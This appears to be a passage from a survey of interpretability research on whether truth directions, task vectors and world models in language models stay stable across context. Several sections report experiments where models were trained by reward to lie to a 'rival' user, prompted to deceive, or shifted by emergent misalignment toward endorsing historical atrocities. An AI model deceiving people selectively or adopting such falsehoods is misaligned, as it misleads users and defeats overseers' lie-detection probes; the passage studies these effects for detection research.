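Standardising usually means rescaling both variables to a standard deviation of 1. If the researchers had done this separately for each line, the slope would equal the correlation and could never be below −1. But one slope for Llama 3.1 70B is −5.30, so they must have used some other scaling. The paper doesn't explain it, so a steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean a less robust model. The direct questions also gave the opposite result for size, with a slope of −0.37 for the 70B model and −0.64 for the 8B model. The fact that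 most slopes are negative is better evidence than their exact values.

A slope near zero can be misleading too, because a probe that starts close to chance can't get much worse. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of sizes for this reason. Gemma 3 4B may have a similar problem. Its linear probe had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, with standard errors that also round to zero, which would make sense if the probe had never learned to separate the statements.

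### Does noise remove the information?

Typos are the weakest evidence in the study, because some of the decline may have nothing to do with unstable representations. A typo can turn "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but still labeled true. Even if the model's representation were stable, a probe that correctly classified the new sentence as false would be scored as wrong.

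Stray punctuation leaves all the letters in place, but it splits words into unusual tokens that the model has to put back together. Unusual word order and translation are better tests because they keep the meaning, although machine translation may introduce errors of its own. Changing the word order also causes a problem because the probes read only the last token. In an ordinary sentence like "Tehran is in Iran", this is often the word that makes the statement true or false. After reordering, that word may come earlier, and the model has to carry the information forward to the last token.

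The researchers also chose the layer where each probe worked best on the unaltered text, which may put the altered versions at a disadvantage. A useful control would have the model restore the original sentence before judging it. If it then judged correctly, the altered text must have contained enough information, and a written chain of thought could recover from the change.

### Task vectors that depend on the format

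The representation of a task can also change with the format of the question. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can infer from the examples that it should name the opposite. Earlier research found that summing the outputs of a few attention heads gives a vector, called a function vector, that can make a model carry out such a task. Researchers often took this vector to represent the concept itself, here "opposite".

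In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a concept keeps its representation when the question format changes. They used seven concepts, including opposites, synonyms and past tenses, in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. A concept's function vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

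They chose the heads for the function vectors by activation patching, keeping those that did most to restore the right answer in a scrambled prompt. They then selected a second set of heads, whose outputs were similar whenever the concept was the same, whatever the format. The sum of these outputs is a "concept vector". The top five heads in the two sets did not overlap in any of the four models.

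To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed examples of opposites with translations from English to French. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added vectors for "opposite" taken from three formats. The table gives the largest increases in probability, in percentage points:

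| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet" and "mild". The function vector from French questions therefore contained both the concept and the language. The one from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model write an answer's opening bracket. The concept vector produced "sweet" every time.

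However, concept vectors had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept, whereas function vectors could start the task without any. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may recognise the task while the function heads carry it out, or that the concept heads are merely a backup. In either case, a researcher who finds a stable representation of "opposite" can't assume that it produces the answer. The stability of the concept vectors is also less surprising because the researchers selected their heads for being stable across these same formats.

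### Stable relations between moving concepts

If individual vectors change with context, the relations among them might still provide the stability that a chain of reasoning needs. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, argue that a concept is stable because its relations to other concepts stay consistent as context moves it. They placed about a thousand words in a neutral prompt and in five others that each emphasized the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge about it. They measured how each word's hidden state moved from the neutral prompt to each of the others.

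The words moved in many different directions, and the most common direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation. But there were patterns in how they moved. Concrete words, for example, varied less in direction than abstract ones. The words also moved in similar ways in different models. The researchers used which words moved alike in Qwen2.5-7B to partly predict how a word would move in Llama 3.1 8B, and the predictions were much better than when they shuffled the words.

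These experiments compare different models in the same context, so agreement between the models is weak evidence that relations within one model stay constant across contexts. "Whale" might be closer to "cow" in a prompt about categories and to "shark" in a prompt about appearance. If two models both made this change, they would agree in each context even though the relations among the three animals had changed.

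Other work provides more direct evidence. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that numbers keep a stable set of relations across tasks, and that linear formulas can largely convert the representations for one task into those for another. The correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 that Shi and colleagues found also come from comparing different versions of the same questions within one model, and they cover a much wider range of facts.

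Stable relations are enough for some reasoning steps but not for others. Suppose a new context shifts the representations of all opening years, so that later layers read each one as 20 years too late. Tower Bridge's opening would move from 1894 to 1914, and the Sydney Harbour Bridge's from 1932 to 1952. The model would still order the bridges correctly and get the 38-year gap right, but it would wrongly place Tower Bridge's opening in the twentieth century.

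## Whether statements stay marked as true during a conversation

Over several turns, a user can lead a language model to take on a character or defend a view, and the model then gives answers it wouldn't have given at the start. Its hidden states may still separate true answers from false ones, or they may begin to represent the false ones as true. If they represent false answers as true, a later step that relies on this representation starts from a mistake about what is true.

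### How to fit a truth direction

To look for a representation of truth, researchers store the hidden state at the last token of a few hundred statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The simplest method then takes a difference of averages, as in steering:

truth direction = average hidden state of true statements − average hidden state of false statements

A new statement's score is the dot product of its hidden state and this direction. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and that true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0). A new statement with the hidden state (2.8, 5) would score 5.6, close to the average true statement's 6 and far from the average false statement's 2.

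Marks and Tegmark used this method to build a truth probe in 2023. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) recounts their findings that a direction fitted on one set of simple statements also worked on other sets, and that pushing hidden states along it could make a model call false statements true. Many later studies instead use logistic regression, which searches for the direction that best predicts the labels.

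### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tracked a truth direction through whole conversations, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions about general facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. For each question, they inserted first one answer and then the other as the model's reply, and read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". This let them compare the right and wrong answers regardless of which answer the model would have given.

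After fitting a direction on 90% of the questions, they tested it on the rest with a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. It still adds 5 if a conversation lowers both scores by 4. But if the scores change to −1 for "No" and 2 for "Yes", the question adds −3. A negative margin means the wrong answers score higher overall.

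In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including one in which the model said that the Earth was larger than the sun. After these three turns, the margin on new questions was negative, and the model's own accuracy on general facts had fallen from 99.0% to 11.8%.

One explanation is that the direction had only ever measured which answer the model was supposed to give, which before opposite day was always the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on both ordinary questions and opposite-day versions of them, all labelled by the true answer. They then used this direction in their main experiments.

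### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In the first, taken from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the second, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres of the body in some Indian religious traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. They tested general questions and questions about the topic at different points in each conversation.

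The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic, it became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
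| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", were meant to be independent of the conversation, but accuracy on them dropped by more than a quarter after the conversation about chakras. A conversation can therefore affect answers somewhat beyond its topic. Philosophers dispute the right answers to questions like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), so the consciousness results depend on which answers are counted as right. The questions about chakras are less ambiguous.

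The flip appeared in nearly all the layers from which truth could be read reliably. It also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying one. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed it too, but the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed, perhaps because it makes less use of earlier text.

The flip could reverse quickly. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the model reviewed and criticised its earlier replies. The margin then moved much of the way back, but not above zero. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

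Openly fictional stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after the model told a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma, but still far less than in the conversations. A likely reason is that the model made the false claims in its own voice in the conversations. But there were only two stories, so other differences between them and the conversations could also matter.

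The researchers also tried steering the model. They used a direction, fitted at the token just before the answer, that separates questions answered "yes" from those answered "no". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras, though after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. A steering method that works on short prompts can therefore have the opposite effect in a long conversation. This result doesn't show that the flipped truth direction controls the answers, because the researchers steered along a different direction at a different token.

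### The secret bit

A probe's score can flip even when the truth is still readable from the hidden states. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| User | Secret bit | Expected answer |
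|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The secret bit and the expected answer are the same in every example, so labelling by either one produces the same probe, and the researcher can't tell from this data which of the two it measures. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the secret bit and the expected answer must add up to 1.

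Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival in every trial tested. On those trials, a probe fitted only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit at the final layer, which means 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same trials, so the first probe's result doesn't mean that the model had learned to hide the truth.

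Reversing the sign of the first probe would also give a high score with rivals, but the reversed probe would fail with allies. The second probe had to fit both groups. A weighted sum of the expected answer and the user's role can't do this, because the true bit equals the expected answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. The final layer must therefore contain information about the bit beyond the expected answer and the user's role.

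This further information might just be copied from the prompt, which states the bit outright. In another version of the experiment, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both kinds of user then scored no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, so it wasn't just reading a copied token. However, the models didn't deceive rivals reliably in this version. The probe fitted on both kinds of user also had about twice as many examples as the one fitted on allies, so part of its advantage in the main experiment could come from the extra data.

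A probe fitted on allies doesn't always follow the expected answer. Two other models that Jayabahu trained gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, yet probes fitted on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 at predicting the true bit with rivals. The labels are consistent with a probe following either the truth or the expected answer, and only a test in which the two differ can show which one it follows.

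### Refitting the probe

Another problem is that results can vary widely when researchers fit a new probe for each condition. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts (standing instructions) for the game. With a new probe for each prompt, fitted on allies, the AUROC for the true bit with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single probe fitted on a separate reference prompt and then left unchanged, it ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

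For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfectly accurate with allies. The truth was still readable along the old direction, but someone who saw only the new probe's score might think that this prompt had inverted the model's representation of truth.

But an unchanged probe can also be misleading. Jayabahu fitted directions on the version of the game that states the bit, then tested them on the version where the model has to infer it. The AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes fitted on the second version reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting results for both the unchanged and the new probes.

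Both problems affect *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which models judged statements under neutral, honest and deceptive prompts. The deceptive prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10%. Probes could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" under all three prompts. The researchers concluded that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the answer.

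The experiment doesn't establish that truth stays on the same direction across prompts, because the researchers trained separate probes for each prompt, and the probes learned to predict the answer the model was told to give. Their good predictions show only that the answer is readable before the model writes it. Long and colleagues also found that internal features changed much more between the honest and deceptive prompts than between the honest and neutral ones, especially in the early and middle layers. Some of these changes may represent the instruction to deceive rather than the truth of the statements.

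### Does the objection apply to the conversations?

Lampinen and colleagues avoided the simplest form of the problem, because the data they used to fit the direction included opposite-day questions, where the true answer and the expected answer differ. They also kept the direction fixed throughout a conversation, so refitting can't explain the flip.

However, opposite day separates truth from only one alternative. In that game, the model plays someone who knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun and says the reverse. In the chakras conversation, it plays someone who sincerely believes the false claims. For a question whose true answer is "no", the contexts compare as follows:

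| Context | Used in fitting | True answer | What the character believes | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chakras conversation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In all the data used to fit the direction, the true answer matches what the character believes. A direction that measures the character's beliefs would fit those data just as well as one that measures truth, and it would flip in the chakras conversation. The stable results on general facts don't rule this out, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

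So Jayabahu's objection still applies in a modified form. The experiments show that a direction that seems to measure truth well can fail on the topic of a conversation. They don't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. A better test would add conversations in which the model sincerely defends false claims on other topics, label the answers by whether they are actually true, and refit the direction. If the new direction still classified the answers about chakras correctly, the truth would have been readable even where the first direction failed.

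### One truth direction or several?

The conversations might also flip one truth direction and leave others intact. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that some directions in a model work for many kinds of truth and others for only one. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes fitted on any one of these five domains also worked well on the others.

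But the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. With these reversed labels, a probe that detects literal truth should score close to 0, and a probe that detects whether the model met the user's expectations should score close to 1. A score near 0.5 suggests the probes measured neither cleanly.

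A probe fitted on all the datasets together worked on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence for a general truth direction. But since one dataset labels true statements as lies, this direction can't measure literal truth alone. They acknowledge that it may combine several narrower directions. When they removed the shared directions from the hidden states, they still found others that worked on one kind of statement and were close to chance on the rest.

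Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the narrower directions raised the odds of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered those odds by about 7%. These effects are small, but they suggest that a direction can be good for detecting falsehoods and still contribute little to producing correct answers.

How well a probe generalizes also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC close to 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because it had learned a pattern that reverses when a sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Adding the question "Is the following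 correct?" before a statement also turned the truth direction for simple facts almost at right angles to the original.

Probes were worse at detecting truth when it depended on intermediate results. A probe fitted on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 did much worse on (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, and worse still with three operations. A probe fitted on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities, although one fitted on five cities reached 0.82. Many statements in a long chain of reasoning are intermediate results of this kind, so a probe fitted on simple facts may be a poor check on them. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the model itself could judge the harder statements, so some of the low scores may reflect the model's mistakes.

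### Playing characters from the past

If conversations can flip a truth direction because the model is playing a role, then asking it to play Charles Darwin should have a similar effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They compared false statements that each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

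The probe scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the character 98.4% of the time, but the scores for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. Prompts and examples also had little effect on the truth representation. A longer training method, which included self-descriptions written in character, raised the scores for such claims by about 0.12.

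The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. False statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people responsible for them moved by 0.28. This training also rotated the truth direction, so the researchers fitted new probes for the trained models. The original model's probe also showed a shift at least as large, so refitting does not explain the shift.

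These results seem to conflict with the flips in Gemma. One possible reason is that a prompt like "You are Darwin" makes the role explicit, as a request for a story does, and openly fictional stories also had little effect on Gemma. In the replayed conversations, the role developed over several turns under the model's own name. The two studies also used different models and ways of measuring truth. Applying both methods to the same conversations would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

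### What a flip means for later steps

If a conversation leads a model to represent a false claim as true and later steps use this representation, the model may reject correct conclusions that contradict the claim and accept wrong ones that follow from it. If later steps don't use it, the chain of reasoning may be unaffected, but the change is still a problem for researchers who use the probe to detect false statements.

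Schouten and colleagues came closest to measuring whether statements stay marked as true. They gave Llama 2 13B school science questions with relevant premises. For example, the model can infer that New York has its shortest days in December from the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. In layers 8 to 14, the researchers shifted the hidden states of the premises along a direction that separates true from false, away from the true side. They then used the same direction to score the conclusion.

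Conclusions that followed from the premises scored up to about ten percentage points lower, and conclusions that contradicted them scored higher. Both scores should have fallen if the push had simply spread to later tokens, so this is good evidence that a premise's position on the truth direction affects how the model represents a conclusion. However, the researchers measured the probe's score for the conclusion, not the model's final answer, and they moved the premises along that direction artificially instead of through a conversation.

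They also found that, for probes fitted without premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise often changed a conclusion's score about as much as a relevant one did. Some score changes during a conversation may therefore have nothing to do with inference.

Sturgeon and colleagues measured the model's answers instead. They inserted a false claim as the model's own statement and then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on it. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

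| Training | Shift toward true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models with larger shifts reasoned from false claims more often, but the rows aren't fully comparable. The characters' claims differ from those used for emergent misalignment, and the shift of 0.28 covers only statements about historical evil, while the other two figures in that row cover 13 categories. A flip may make reasoning from a false claim more likely, but it doesn't seem necessary, since the first row shows that a model can reason this way even when its truth score has hardly moved.

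None of these studies measured a model's later inferences after a conversation had flipped whether the model represented a claim as true or false. To test this directly, researchers could take a model that had come to represent a claim about chakras as true and ask it a question that depends on the claim. They would then shift the model's representation of the claim back toward false and see whether the answer changed. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test this with their main measurements because they read the model's hidden states only after inserting an answer.

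A simple precaution is to check important premises in a new conversation, where Gemma still answered most of the questions about chakras correctly.

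## City maps and game boards reconstructed from sequences

Some of what a chain of reasoning relies on changes with every step, unlike a fact such as the capital of France. A model that follows directions through a city has to represent where it is after each turn, and a model that follows a board game has to represent which pieces are on the board. Computer scientists call such a situation a state, and they often use "world model" to mean an internal representation of the possible states and the rules that connect them.

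Most studies of this question train a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a single city or game, so the researchers know the true state at every point. But these models have at most about 1.5 billion parameters and were not trained on ordinary text. The results therefore show how state tracking can fail but don't measure how often it fails in the strongest language models.

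### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N" or "SW". The models never saw a map. The researchers trained separate models on shortest routes, on shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and on random walks through the streets.

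All the models did very well by the usual measures. The turn they ranked highest was almost always legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

However, legal moves can be weak evidence that a model represents the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a model that represents nothing about the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

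### Testing for the same state

The researchers therefore designed two tests that compare longer continuations. Imagine a taxi on a street with five intersections, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. It starts at intersection 1 and can move one intersection east (E) or west (W) at a time.

| Route so far | Taxi is at | Legal next moves | Can it go W W next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | E or W | No |
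| E E W | 2 | E or W | No |
| E E | 3 | E or W | Yes |

The routes E and E E W reach the same intersection, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. If it allows W W after E E W but not after E, it fails the compression test. The routes E and E E reach different intersections, but the legal next moves are the same at both, so comparing single moves can't distinguish them. To pass the distinction test, the model has to allow W W after E E and reject it after E.

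Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each move in it a probability above 1%. These are their results:

| Training data | Probe reads the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest routes | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Recall is the share of continuations legal from only one of two intersections that the model also allowed from only that one.

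The compression test is strict because a single mismatch fails a pair of routes. For each pair, the researchers generated 30 continuations after one route and checked them after the other. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, about half of all pairs would fail (0.977^30 ≈ 0.50).

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't follow the real ones. The map for the random-walk model had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

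### What a detour does to a good route

To see whether this matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid, by the chance of a detour at each turn:

| Training data | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
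| Varied shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of routes that long have no detour (0.99^38). The model's success rate was 69%, so a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin most routes, even though the model could make dozens of correct turns in a row without one.

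The random-walk model did much better, presumably because its training routes were already indirect. But when the researchers forced it 75% of the time to take the turn it had rated least likely, only 51% of its routes were valid.

### A good map and an uncertain position

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They calculated a direction for each intersection by averaging the model's hidden states when a taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. With these directions, they could read the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

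They also tested whether the model uses this position. With a taxi one turn from its destination, they changed the model's hidden state to represent another intersection, from which a different turn led to the destination. The model chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the researchers used random intersections. The model also represented most streets. For 77% of them, when the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the model a legal turn, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other.

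To reach a destination, the model uses a separate representation of the destination's direction. When the researchers removed this representation, the model's success rate on the longest trips fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of its turns were still legal.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to how the model stores positions. Its 4,516 directions for intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the model act as if it were at another intersection, where different turns are legal. Removing the noise lowered the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

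The signal was weakest late in a ride when the taxi was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of situations in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map, but they accounted for 57% of the rides with illegal turns. The strange streets on the reconstructed map therefore appeared largely because the model no longer tracked the taxi's location.

This is a base error in the position, even though the map is accurate. Many such errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. The model also uses its representations of earlier positions, which can correct the error.

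When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Many detour rides still failed, so a weak position signal at that layer can't fully explain the failures.

Their results also show that a low compression score doesn't prove that the model represents one place as two. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, they could read the same, correct intersection from the model at the end of both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. The failures arose later, when the continuations led into long and unfamiliar rides.

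But the original criticism still holds for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the model trained on exact shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on varied routes. The 91% and 92% from the earlier probes are averages over many examples, which may hide poor results at rarely visited intersections.

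Changes to training have helped somewhat. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model trained to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token scored 0.71 on compression for the taxi data, compared with 0.65 for a standard model. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several tokens at once treat routes to the same state more alike but become slightly worse at telling different states apart.

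### Reading an Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of legal moves. A nonlinear probe could read the board from its hidden states, but a linear probe did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the model represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. A linear probe trained with these labels could read the board.

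Researchers also edited the model's hidden state so that a square on the Othello board appeared to hold a different disc, and the model then predicted the moves that would be legal on the edited board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends this work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports that all of them learned similar board features.

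The result depends on the training games. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two Othello models. The one trained on synthetic games had a compression score of 0.98 and still produced at least 96% valid games when detours were added. The one trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00, and its share of valid games fell to 66% with detours on 1% of moves and to 5% with detours on 10%. Strong players choose only a small fraction of the legal moves, much as shortest routes use only a small fraction of the possible turns.

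### Why the results can all be right

A model can play legal moves and have a board state that can be read from its internal activations, yet still treat the same board differently depending on how the game reached it. To play legally, a model needs to know only enough about the board to find a legal move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an Othello model to write out the board. The model often wrote boards that had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

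A probe with high accuracy on individual squares can also get many whole boards wrong. If it reads each square correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on only 53% of boards (0.99^64). An edit that changes the predicted moves shows that the model uses the edited squares in that position, but not that two orders of play leading to the same board produce the same representation.

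Othello-GPT may also build its board from many local rules that aren't always consistent with each other. Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis that calls these rules a "bag of heuristics". *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) likewise says earlier work showed a fragmented world model, and warns that probes can make such a model look sound.

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on 100 examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to every sequence of moves that reaches it. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, using scores on which 1 is perfect:

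| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The trained model was worse at telling boards apart, especially boards with the same legal moves. Likewise, the taxi model gave similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns.

However, when the new task was to judge which player had more discs, the model trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained model 75.4%. The trained model must therefore contain useful information about the board, and the test with random labels may partly measure how easily fine-tuning can use that information.

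### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

The same paper trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

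Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But a formula search also fits errors, so the five formulas may only describe noisy predictions. Fine-tuning could also be part of the problem. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a model to test it can corrupt the physics it has learned.

The researchers also asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to fill in missing force values for five solar systems, and most of the results were poor. The prompt didn't identify the values as forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

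Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the transformer received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model had to learn any order among them from training, as it does with number tokens. A linear probe could then recover the coordinates from the embeddings only roughly (R² ≈ 0.86). Without accurate positions, the model can't calculate distances well, let alone forces.

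They trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that the models learned to tolerate small errors. What a probe could read then depended on how many earlier positions the model could see:

| Visible positions | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, and it predicted distant positions more accurately than the model given two. A model can therefore predict an orbit accurately without representing force, but the omission becomes a problem if a later step requires the force.

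These probes are weak evidence that a model calculates forces. Over a short time step, the force on the planet is roughly proportional to

next position − 2 × current position + previous position

A linear probe can therefore recover the components of the force from any hidden state that contains all three positions, even if the model never calculates the force separately.

### Keeping track of swaps

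How can a transformer update a state many times in one forward pass? Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that had to work out the final order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one by one, but the researchers found no evidence that the models did this. Instead, the models combined neighbouring rearrangements, then combined the results:

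| Layer | What the model combines, for eight rearrangements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 |
| 3 | 1–8 |

Each additional layer doubles the number of rearrangements the model can handle, so ten layers would in principle be enough for 1,024. The middle layers represent combined rearrangements rather than the current order of the objects, so a probe may fail to find that order there even when the model is tracking it correctly.

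Some models also used a shortcut, tracking whether the order of the objects was "even" or "odd". Swapping two objects always changes one to the other, so tracking this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. The models then had to find the right order among the remaining 60, and they had trouble learning to do that reliably. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and it sometimes made a large difference on long sequences.

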